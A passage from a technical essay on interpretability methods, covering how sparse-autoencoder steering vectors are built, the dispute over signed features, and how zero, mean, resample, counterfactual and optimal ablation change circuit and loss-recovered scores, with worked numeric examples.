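| Encode Q | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Encode P | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q's values minus P's | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

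The last row correctly describes a move away from "left" and towards "right", but it decodes to (1, 0) instead of the true difference, (2, 0). The SAE reconstructs P and Q with errors of (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting the first error from the second gives an error of (1, 0) in the difference. The vertical errors cancel because they are equal, and the horizontal errors add up because they have opposite signs.

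This can be a serious problem when the difference is small. Suppose the squared distance of each activation vector from the mean is 100, and the SAE misses 10% of it. If the two errors are unrelated, the squared error in the difference is about 20. If the squared length of the difference is 25, that error is 80% of what the method was meant to explain. Averaging over many pairs reduces the part of the error that varies between pairs, but not any part that always points the same way. Mayne and colleagues raised the problem of combining two errors but didn't measure it, and they left open whether a vector built this way steers as well as the original.

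Encoding first has since become a common way to build steering vectors from SAE features. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) keeps features that are consistently active on one side of the prompt pairs and inactive on the other. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes the general recipe, which classifies features as positive or negative by the sign of the average difference.

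Subtracting after decoding removes the centre from the formula, but its influence can remain. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers image models by multiplying the active feature values by a factor γ, decoding, and subtracting the ordinary reconstruction. The centre b cancels and leaves

(γ − 1) W_dec z = (γ − 1)(x̂ − b),

which is a push away from the centre. For Q, with the centre at (4, 3), the push is along (1, 1). If the centre moves to (0, 0) and nothing else changes, the push is along (9, 7).

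Another option is to skip the encoder biases and project the steering vector onto each feature's direction. For (2, 0) this gives +2 for "right", −2 for "left" and 0 for "up", and the calculation uses no origin. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ranks features this way, and interprets the projection as the rate at which a feature's value changes as the vector grows. It also warns that the features that respond most may not be the ones that affect the output most. Projection also doesn't separate features whose directions overlap, so it would give feature 3517 a positive number too, for the same reason as before.

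In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train a new SAE on differences between activation vectors. They match each positive vector with a similar negative one and subtract, so what remains is mostly the effect of context. Their SAE has no centre and no decoder bias, so a difference with no active features decodes to zero. This choice makes sense because the average difference is close to the steering vector, and centring would remove what they want to explain. They found components related to refusal in a vector for unsafe answers, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

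The feature values are still non-negative, so a dictionary trained on "unsafe minus safe" generally can't express "safe minus unsafe". The choice of negative examples also matters. For a medical steering vector, the negative examples were general instructions, so that whatever the model does for any instruction would cancel out.

### The dispute over signed features

These workarounds raise the question of whether feature values should be non-negative. On one view they should, because a feature is either absent or present to some degree. A text can't contain a negative amount of Arabic script, so a negative value would have no meaning. This agrees with Olah's picture of a feature as a ray that shrinks back to zero. Differences between feature values can still be negative, since one text can contain less Arabic script than another.

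Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that many concepts are directions with a meaning at both ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. A non-negative SAE has to use two features for each of these concepts or lose one end. Their AbsTopK encoder keeps the k scores largest in absolute value, with their signs. With scores of 3, −5 and 1 and k = 1, TopK keeps the 3 and AbsTopK keeps the −5. In their main example, one feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

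They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models and compared them on six tasks at two layers of each model. AbsTopK scored best in 40 of the 48 comparisons and tied in one. They also steered two of the models to behave more safely. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, the score on HarmBench, a safety test built from harmful requests, rose from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 79.1 with JumpReLU and 78.2 with TopK. The score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, fell from 77.3 to 75.9, 75.0 and 75.2 respectively. Steering with a plain difference of means did about as well as AbsTopK, and had slightly higher safety scores in the other three settings.

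These results support AbsTopK as a method, but they are weaker evidence about whether concepts have two ends. A signed feature can replace two non-negative features with opposite directions, so at equal width the AbsTopK dictionary has twice as many directions to choose from. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data in which every concept had two ends. Their signed SAE with 128 features and a non-negative one with 256 had nearly identical reconstruction error. On real activation vectors from two language models, a signed SAE half as wide as a non-negative one explained either a larger share of the variance or a share at most 0.025 smaller, and it had far fewer dead features.

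They then checked whether the two sides of a signed feature were opposites. They sampled 150 features that fired in both directions and gave two language-model judges the texts from each side, without saying which method had produced the feature. The judges agreed on 135 features and called 2 of them (1.5%) coherent opposites. They judged the two sides unrelated in 64% of cases, about the same as for random pairings of features (65%). For AbsTopK features, they judged the sides unrelated in 59% of cases. The judges agreed with each other only moderately and often could not interpret one of the sides. Even so, this is strong evidence that a signed feature usually holds two separate concepts that rarely occur together, though the man and woman feature looks like an exception.

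Wieciech and colleagues also paired features with nearly opposite directions in non-negative SAEs, and the judges found the two features unrelated in 63% of cases. Opposite directions therefore don't imply opposite meanings in either kind of dictionary.

Signed features behaved consistently when the researchers changed their values. They set each feature to a strongly positive and a strongly negative value and compared the changes in the model's next-token predictions. A score of 1 means the two changes are exact opposites. Signed features averaged 0.83, while random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49 because a push in either direction degraded the predictions in similar ways. Very small edits in any direction should score close to 1, since their effects are nearly linear. The result shows that the model responds roughly linearly over the whole range of a signed feature, which could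 be true whether or not either end matches a concept we can name.

### Whether "opposite" depends on the centre

Whether a signed feature's value is positive or negative depends on where its zero is. If the horizontal feature in the small dictionary is signed, P and Q look like opposites when the centre is (4, 3), but like a weaker and a stronger case of the same thing when it is (0, 0). Similarly, moving the centre can change whether "woman" is negative, but not whether "man" is further along the direction. AbsTopK also has an encoder bias for each feature, which can move that feature's zero independently of the others. Because AbsTopK selects features by absolute value, moving a zero can change which features are active as well as their signs.

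Wieciech and colleagues prove a similar result for their encoder, which has separate thresholds for positive and negative values. For example, thresholds of 3 and 1 are equivalent to thresholds of 2 and 2 with the bias lowered by 1. A feature that seems harder to activate on one side may just have its zero in a different place.

Non-negative dictionaries also depend on the choice of origin, which determines how many features a concept gets. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) wanted to explain why SAEs on Gemma 2 learn pairs of frequently active features with opposite directions, and why these pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative feature values. He worked out the best dictionary for data that vary along a single line, with a penalty on the sum of the feature values. When the penalty is small, the best origin is the median, because it minimises the total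 distance to the data. If more than half of the data are at the lowest value, the median is also there, and one feature is enough. Otherwise the median is above the lowest value, and the dictionary needs one feature for the data on each side of it.

Suppose five tokens have the values 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4 along some direction. The median is 0, so the last two tokens activate one feature and the first three activate none. If the values are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, the median is 2, so the tokens at 4 activate one feature and the tokens at 0 activate its opposite. A token at 0 lacks the concept in the first dataset and has the opposite concept in the second, although its activation vector is the same in both.

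Dorrell confirmed the switch from one feature to two in simulation. The paired features in Gemma 2 are each active on at most half of the tokens, which fits the theory, although the theory covers an ideal dictionary and a real encoder may not reach the optimum. For high-dimensional data, the best centre under the same conditions is the geometric median, and the number of features needed depends on how many separate rays from that point are required to reach all the data.

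The centre also affects what a steering vector appears to do. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a steering vector may have no single interpretation, because its effect on the features depends on the activation vector it is added to. In the small dictionary with the centre at (4, 3), adding (2, 0) to (1, 4) lowers "left" from 2.5 to 0.5 and leaves "right" inactive. Adding it to (5, 4) raises "right" from 0.5 to 2.5 and leaves "left" inactive. The same steering vector weakens one feature or strengthens the other, depending on which side of the centre the activation vector is on.

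## What replaces an ablated component

Researchers ablate whole components of a network as well as single features, and in both cases they have to choose a replacement value.

The ablated component is usually an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP layer, which processes the vector at each token separately. Either one adds its output to the activation vector that later layers take as input. Ablation replaces that output with another value, and the resulting rise in loss, called the ablation gap, depends on both the component and the replacement.

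### The kinds of ablation

| Ablation | What replaces the output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero in every entry | What if the component were deleted? |
| Mean | Its average over a set of inputs | What if it gave its usual output on every input? |
| Resample | Its output on another input, drawn at random | What if its output came from an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched input with a relevant detail changed | Does it carry that detail? |
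| Optimal | The constant that harms the model least | How well could the model do if this output never varied? |

Setting a component's output to zero is the same as removing the component, because components add their outputs to a shared vector. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used this equivalence to shrink models in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Setting the output to its mean is the same as replacing the component with a constant bias.

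*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose a head outputs 7 on every prompt of a task, and later layers rely on that 7. Zero ablation may break the model, but mean, resample and optimal ablation all replace 7 with 7 and have no effect. The head is necessary for the network to run normally, but its output carries no information about which prompt the model is reading.

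An example shows how far the other methods can differ. A component outputs 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, and the network's final output is that number squared, either 16 or 36.

| Ablation | Replacement | Network's output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 776 |
| Mean | 5 | 25 | 101 |
| Resample | 4 or 6, at random | 16 or 36 | 200 |
| Optimal | 5.1 | 26 | 100 |

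The result of counterfactual ablation depends on how inputs are paired. The error is always 400 if each input's partner comes from the other half, and zero if the partner differs only in a detail the component ignores.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argued that optimal ablation is the right one of these methods for measuring importance. They define a component's importance by the best performance the model could have achieved on the task without that component.

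They define performance as closeness to the full model's predictions, and they require everything except the component to stay as it was. They take "without it" to mean that the replacement carries no information about the input, a condition they call total ablation. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all meet this condition. Counterfactual ablation doesn't, because its replacement comes from a matched input that shares most of its words with the original.

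The last requirement, that performance be the best achievable, depends on distinguishing two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of information the component supplied. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information. It can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with the other components so badly that later layers receive a combination they never saw in training. If neither of two replacements carries information about the input but one does more damage, missing information can't explain the extra damage.

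Suppose a model has two equally common inputs with different answers, gives the correct answer to each a probability of 100%, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the later layers lost that information and made the best prediction possible without it, they would give each answer a probability of 50%. The loss, measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original prediction, would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the later layers instead received the component's output on the other input, they would give the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the loss would be infinite.

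The proof that optimal ablation gives the smallest gap is short. Write M(X) for the full model's prediction on input X, M(X, a) for its prediction when a replaces the component's output, and L for the loss. The expected loss with a constant a is

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

and optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimises g. Now consider any total ablation, with a replacement A that may be random. Since A is independent of X, knowing that A = a doesn't change the distribution of inputs, so the expected loss in that case is g(a). The overall gap is the average of g(A), which can't be lower than the minimum of g:

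E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

In the example above, resampling draws 4 or 6, and g is 200 for both, while its minimum is 100. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the replacement in that method depends on X, so a well-matched counterfactual can score zero when the best constant scores 100.

There is no general formula for a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, so the loss they reach may be slightly above the true minimum. They also show that the mean is already optimal when the loss is squared error and the rest of the network is linear in the component's output. Otherwise the mean can be a poor choice. If a component outputs −5 or 5 equally often and the network squares it, the result is always 25. Mean ablation sets the component to 0, which it never outputs, and produces a squared error of 625, while setting it to either 5 or −5 produces no error.

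### Is importance the best achievable performance?

The proof is sound, so the argument depends on whether "best achievable performance" is what we mean by importance. The optimal gap measures how much the model needs the component's output to vary across the task, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "without the component". For the head that always outputs 7, the gap is zero because its output never varies. Zero is the right answer if we want to know where the model stores the information that distinguishes one prompt from another, but not if we want to know whether the head can be cut out.

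Besides standing in for missing information, a trained constant could activate a mechanism that the model normally leaves idle, which would make the ablated component look less important than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge this but argue that a model is unlikely to keep many idle mechanisms for a complex task, because redundancy wastes capacity. That argument is weaker if real models have a lot of redundancy. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 sets of connections from five small Pythia models for a simple copying task and found that structurally different sets did the same job. Alternative sets therefore seem to be common on simple tasks, such as those Li and Janson used to test their method.

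The optimal gap can include spoofing as well as deletion. If every possible output of a component carries specific information to later layers, even the best constant is slightly misleading. When another method's gap is larger than the optimal gap, the difference is entirely spoofing. Li and Janson concede that importance has no precise definition and that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure is correct. Their argument is strongest as a criticism of the other total ablations, which include avoidable damage in the component's measured importance.

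### How large the difference was in GPT-2

Li and Janson measured the avoidable damage in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers in turn. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in the prompt with different, randomly chosen names. "Counterfactual mean" in the table is the average output over such altered prompts.

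| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual gap | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, about 89% of the zero-ablation gap and 67% of the mean-ablation gap were avoidable. Most of what these methods measured was therefore the effect of an unsuitable replacement.

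The rank correlations matter more to someone who only wants to find the most important components, since a gap that is uniformly too large wouldn't change their order. Zero ablation has the lowest rank correlation, so it changes the order of the components as well as the size of the gaps. But counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard for comparison. Li and Janson chose it because a matched input is less likely to confuse the model than the other earlier replacements, yet they also argue that optimal ablation is better still. The correlation of 0.907 shows that two methods designed to limit spoofing largely agree, but not that either is right.

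The table also shows that the counterfactual gap was at most slightly larger than the optimal gap for half of the components, but more than eight times as large on average. The other half must account for the high average, so the two methods can rank components similarly and still disagree greatly about how much some of them matter.

Averages can also leak information. Li and Janson averaged separately at each token position, but the average at the last position of the longest prompt would have covered only that prompt, so they pooled the later positions.

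They next looked at circuits, which are small subsets of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that account for its behaviour on a task. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit for the indirect object task had a 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The proof guarantees that optimal ablation will beat mean and resample ablation on any given circuit, so only the comparison with counterfactual ablation is a real test.

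With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, search algorithms found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss than a circuit people had worked out by hand. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-made circuit was nearly right and that spoofing had made it look bad. This is plausible, but it assumes that the people who made the circuit had found the important parts.

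The replacement can also change where a model seems to store a fact. In earlier work on GPT-2 XL, researchers added random noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restored the original outputs of a few layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. With noise, no group of five attention layers at the last token restored more than 20.2%. When Li and Janson replaced the noise with an optimal constant, layers 30–34 restored 42.6%. The average for groups centred on layers 15–23 fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The constant thus locates the fact more sharply, but nobody knows the true location well enough to check the result.

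### Circuit scores above 100%

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tests how much a circuit's score depends on the way researchers ablate the rest of the model. For the indirect object task, the score is the logit difference between the right and wrong names with the ablation, as a percentage of the difference without it. If the difference is 4 for the full model and 3 for the circuit alone, the score is 75%.

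A score can exceed 100% because some components reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose that preference is 3 in the full model, with 5 coming from the circuit and −2 from the other components. The same circuit then scores 167% if the replacement for the other components contributes nothing, 133% if it contributes an average of −1, and 67% if it comes from an input on which they contribute −3.

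The original study of the indirect object circuit reported a score of 87%. It used mean ablation on whole components and left each component intact only at the token positions where the circuit was supposed to use it. Miller and colleagues varied these choices. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole components. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised them, and when this was combined with specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%. That combination matches the original hypothesis best, because the original study described the circuit in terms of connections and positions.

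Bayat Makou and colleagues later found an even larger effect from changing the unit of ablation. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected ones, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 98%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Miller and colleagues saw individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They also found that the score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

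Other circuits were just as sensitive to the choice of replacement. One circuit in Pythia 2.8B retrieves which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model leaves accuracy at about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample ablation reduces it to 0%, because the replacement comes from an athlete in a different sport and the model outputs that sport instead. A circuit that contributes nothing can therefore score 33% or 0%, depending on the replacement.

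Miller and colleagues' clearest case is a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained, so its algorithm is known exactly. The model computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit doesn't need this connection under resample ablation, which leaves it unchanged, but does need it under zero ablation, which destroys the position information. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit and found that three search algorithms failed to recover it, but those algorithms used or approximated resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the reference circuit and had all three algorithms work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

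They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Someone who wants the indirect object circuit to include the mechanism that decides to output a name should use zero ablation, and someone who takes that decision as given should use mean ablation. This undermines the idea of a single correct circuit for a set of prompts. Some choices are still worse than others, because a replacement can do damage unrelated to either version of the task.

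### Peak ablation

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed another constant, the neuron's most common value. They suspected that a neuron has a default value when nothing relevant is present, and that its most common value indicates this default better than its average does. Their method, peak ablation, sorts a neuron's values into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. If a neuron's values have two peaks, the average may fall between them, at a value the neuron rarely takes.

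One study ablated randomly chosen neurons inside the attention heads of four models and measured how often each model's top prediction was correct. The resample column gives the best result among the sources tried: random characters, random tokens and generated text for language models, and random pixels for ViT, an image model.

| Model and share ablated | No ablation | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample |
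|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 50% | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 27.0% |
| RoBERTa, 50% | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 24.8% |
| ViT, 50% | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| OPT 1.3B, 90% | 55.1% | 12.8% | 12.6% | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| RoBERTa, 90% | 73.0% | 6.4% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 7.6% |

The three constants are close because most of these neurons have values centred near zero. Peak ablation does slightly better than the other two in the language models at 50%, but not in ViT, and it is the worst of the three in RoBERTa at 90%. Resampling did far more damage at 50%, which fits Li and Janson's account, since half of the neurons then carry information about one input and half about another. But the random inputs were also unlike ordinary text, so the result is weak evidence about resampling from the same task.

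### Comparisons since 2025

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, dealt with part of the scoring problem. They define a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the model's preference for the original answer over the counterfactual one, and "empty" means that every component is ablated. This fixes the bottom of the scale at zero for any replacement. They then compute f at many circuit sizes and report two summaries. One rewards circuits for performing well, even above 100%. The other, the circuit–model distance, measures how far f is from 1 in either direction, so a circuit that outperforms the model loses points for it.

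They also compared replacements within one search method, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, the distance was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Random circuits scored 0.75. In Qwen-2.5, a newer model, the three distances were much closer, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.16 in the same order. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, they were 0.07, 0.21 and 0.11.

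Counterfactual ablation won these comparisons, but Mueller and colleagues say this is expected because the benchmark also used it to evaluate every circuit. They knew the true circuit for one model, so there they could score each search by how reliably it ranked true connections above false ones. The order reversed on this test, with means scoring 0.78, optimal constants 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73. These differences are small and come from a single model, but they do not support the view that counterfactual values find truer circuits. The benchmark also does not fully test Li and Janson's proposal, because Mueller and colleagues trained the constants once, in advance, instead of together with the circuit.

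The choice of replacement value can change which methods score well. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) repeats its evaluation on an extended version of the benchmark with zeros in place of counterfactual values. Gradient-based methods that had done well did much worse with zeros, while the paper's own method, retrained with zeros, did well in both settings. The bottom of the accuracy scale, set by an empty circuit, also changed, as in the sports example. On some tasks, the empty circuit was right about half the time with zeros but never with counterfactual values.

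Zero ablation remains common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value but uses it for the main experiments, then repeats them with means. Such checks often find little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered the score by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ablated the attention and MLP parts of each layer in GPT-2 small on a factual recall task, and the first MLP layer ranked as most important with zeros, means and swapped values.

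*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests why zero and mean ablation so often give similar results. For each of several grammatical phenomena, the study ablated the 1% of units most involved, then correlated the drops in accuracy from the two methods. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models, including Llama and Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Those five models had average activations very close to zero, so both ablations inserted almost the same value. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero. Agreement between the two methods is therefore reassuring only about models and layers where the average is near zero, and it's worth checking the average before relying on that agreement.

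Keeping only a set of heads can give a different impression of their importance than removing them. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested several ways of selecting heads in Llama models for low-resource languages. One selection retained 69.9% of a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy when everything else was set to zero, but setting the selected heads to zero lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper attributes this to redundant heads in the model, or to zeroing the other heads having removed some that interfered. A high score under zero ablation can therefore partly reflect the removal of interfering heads.

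### Removing a direction through the origin or the mean

Researchers can also remove a single direction from the activation vectors, for example to find out whether a model uses grammatical gender. If d is a direction of length 1 and μ is the average activation vector, the two obvious ways to remove it are

x − (x · d) d

x − ((x − μ) · d) d

Zero ablation of a direction d projects through the origin and sets the amount of d to zero, while mean ablation projects through the mean and sets that amount to its average.

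The points P = (3, 4) and Q = (5, 4) have an average of (4, 4). Removing "right" by projecting through the origin moves both points to (0, 4), while projecting through the mean moves both to (4, 4). P and Q become identical either way, but the first edit moves them by 3 and 5, an average squared distance of 17, and the second moves each by 1. The extra 16 is the square of the average amount of "right", which P and Q share, so removing it does not make them any harder to tell apart.

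*LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing concepts from activation vectors, proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. An edit that replaces each vector x with Px + b, where P is a matrix, achieves this if P removes all covariance between the vectors and the class labels. The constant b doesn't affect whether the erasure works, but it does affect the size of the edit. The edit is smallest when b = μ − Pμ, which leaves the overall average μ unchanged.

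The full formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P_c W (x − μ)

Here W rescales the centred vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P_c picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The rescaling matters when directions are correlated, because the smallest edit is then usually not a perpendicular projection. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a concept with two classes, the formula removes at most one direction in the rescaled space. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the formula reduces to the simple projection through the origin when the average is zero and the vectors already vary equally and independently in every direction.

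Real activation vectors often have a large average, so the choice between projecting through the origin and projecting through the mean affects what an experiment can show. If a model fails after a projection through the origin, the cause may be the loss of the concept or the loss of the offset that the average contributed. Projecting through the mean keeps that offset, which rules out the second explanation. However, later layers are nonlinear, so they may still malfunction on the edited vectors or recover the concept in a way that no linear classifier could. LEACE minimises how far the vectors move, whereas optimal ablation minimises the damage to the model's predictions.

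### Loss recovered

The choice of ablation also enters a standard score for SAEs. To see how much of the information a model needs survives in the reconstruction, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and measure its loss in predicting the next token. They then compare this loss with that of the full model and with a worst case in which they ablate the whole activation vector:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_full) / (L_ablated − L_full)

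Bricken and colleagues used zero ablation as the worst case. Suppose the full model has a loss of 2.5, zero ablation raises it to 12.5, and mean ablation raises it to 7.5.

| Loss with the SAE | Score with zero as the worst case | Score with the mean as the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 99% | 98% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 90% |
| 7.5 | 50% | 0% |

The last row is again the SAE with no working features, which always outputs the average. With zero ablation as the worst case, it recovers half of the loss.

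Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the zero-ablation version to evaluate their gated SAEs, but said mean ablation is better justified. They also point out that the choice can't change which of two SAEs at the same place in a model scores higher, because it only stretches and shifts the scale. In the table, the missing share doubles in every row.

Measurements on Gemma-7B show that zero can be a poor choice of worst case. The model normally has a loss of 2.54. Its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so giving each the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.45. Setting the activation vector to zero after the last layer produces almost exactly this loss, but setting it to zero after layer 13 raises the loss to 30.36. Lost information can't account for the loss above 12.45, because a model without information could still give every token the same probability. The rest of the damage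 is spoofing, and it makes every SAE at that layer look better by comparison.

Scores are also unreliable for comparing different parts of a model. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, zero ablation raises the loss by 17.05 for the main activation vector, by 0.146 for the MLP output and by 0.030 for the attention output. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.03 would therefore score 99.8%, 79% or 0%, depending on where it sits, although it harms the model equally in all three places. At the attention output of layer 27, some SAEs scored above 100%. They had trained on text that differed from Gemma's training data, and on that text replacing the output with its mean lowered the model's loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest reporting the increase in loss directly, which requires no worst case, and they did so in their next comparison of SAEs.

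## Zero or mean when one feature is ablated

Most dictionary features are inactive on most tokens, so zero is usually a feature's most common value, whereas an attention head may never output zero. Zero is therefore a more natural replacement for a feature than for a whole component. Mean ablation seems odd by comparison, because it switches the feature on slightly at every token where it was off.

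The choice between zero and mean ablation can still determine whether a feature appears to raise or lower an output, because the model may respond differently on the tokens that only mean ablation changes.

### The argument for zero

A feature's activation is zero on most inputs, which seems to mean that the concept it represents is absent from them. If so, setting the feature to zero shows what the model would have done without the concept.

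An older result on image networks supports part of this argument. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) points out that replacing a unit's activation with a value it rarely takes would probably damage the network badly. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. Li and Janson found the opposite for GPT-2's heads and layers. Both results make sense if the image units were often at zero, as units after a ReLU tend to be, and GPT-2's components were not.

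Setting a feature to zero also removes the need to choose how strong the edit should be, which is why *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also replaces features with zero.

### When silence does not mean absence

Some features are never zero. Suppose a feature's value lies between 9 and 11 on every token and averages 10. Zero ablation moves every activation vector about 10 units along the feature's direction, to a region where there were no activations before, while mean ablation moves each vector by at most 1 unit. An SAE with a badly placed centre can contain such features, because they reconstruct the average activation that the centre should have supplied.

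A small group of unusual features can also dominate a ranking based on zero ablation. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that zeroing one of the 50 top-ranked features changed the loss by an average of 0.0966 nats per prediction (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). When they excluded the 2.3% of live features most closely aligned with the direction of the model's huge activations, the average for the new top 50 was 0.0130. The same step reduced the average from 0.1101 to 0.0181 in Qwen-2.5-7B but made little difference in Gemma-2-9B. The excluded features are not necessarily always on, since the huge values occur only at certain positions. Still, a large zero-ablation effect may reflect the size of the edit.

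Whether a feature is silent also depends on the rest of the dictionary. Suppose one feature fires on words that begin with "s" and another fires on "snake". If the direction of the "snake" feature already includes the component for an initial "s", the SAE can reconstruct "snake" with one feature instead of two, and the sparsity penalty favours that. The "s" feature is then silent on "snake", although the model still represents the first letter. Researchers call this absorption. Zeroing the "s" feature has no effect on "snake", so the experiment understates how much the model uses the first letter. Mean ablation doesn't fix this, because it adds a little more of the "s" component to a vector that already contains it.

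Another dictionary may divide the same information differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* compares ablating a feature with ablating its closest match in a second SAE, trained on the same layer with a different random seed. Because one feature may correspond to several in the second SAE, the paper also tests weighted sums of features as matches. *ESSI* (2026), which removes concepts from an image generator, notes that a classifier reading the activation vectors directly may still detect a concept through features that the edit did not change.

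Removing one feature can have little effect even when the model uses the concept. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, suppressing a feature only at the image location where it fired most strongly had almost no effect on the classifier. Suppressing it at every location lowered the correct class's score by an average of 0.098 over eight features, compared with nearly zero for random features. The paper concludes that the classifier's evidence is spread over several features and locations.

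Because of the activity threshold, a feature can also be inactive at a point that still contains some of its direction. In the JumpReLU version of the small dictionary of right, left and up, the centre is at (4, 3) and the threshold is 0.5. At the point (4.4, 4), "right" scores 0.4, so it is inactive and the 0.4 stays in the reconstruction error. At Q = (5, 4), "right" has a value of 1, and zero ablation moves Q to (4, 4). Q then contains less "right" than (4.4, 4), where the feature was never active. If later layers add up weak evidence from many tokens, zero ablation leaves all the evidence below the threshold in place.

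Exact zeros may be uncommon in some SAEs. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that they are rare and slightly raises the threshold for treating a feature as active.

Even a reliable "off" value can carry information. Suppose a feature has a value of 4 on plural subjects and 0 on singular ones, and the model uses it to choose between "are" and "is". Zeroing the feature on a plural subject removes the distinction between the two kinds of prompt, but it also wrongly signals a singular subject to later layers, which Li and Janson would call spoofing. The mean, 2, doesn't favour singular or plural as clearly, but no prompt produces a 2, so nobody can predict how the model will treat it.

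### What mean ablation does to silent tokens

The two methods are easiest to compare when the edits are small enough for a first-order estimate. If z is the feature's value on a token, r the replacement and Γ the gradient, or slope, at that token, the output changes by about (r − z)Γ. Averaging over tokens gives

zero ablation: −E[zΓ]

mean ablation: E[(r − z)Γ] = −E[zΓ] + r·E[Γ]

The difference, r·E[Γ], is the effect of adding the constant r to the feature on every token. Mean ablation is therefore zero ablation followed by a small amount of steering towards the feature.

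The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the zero-ablation effect splits into two parts:

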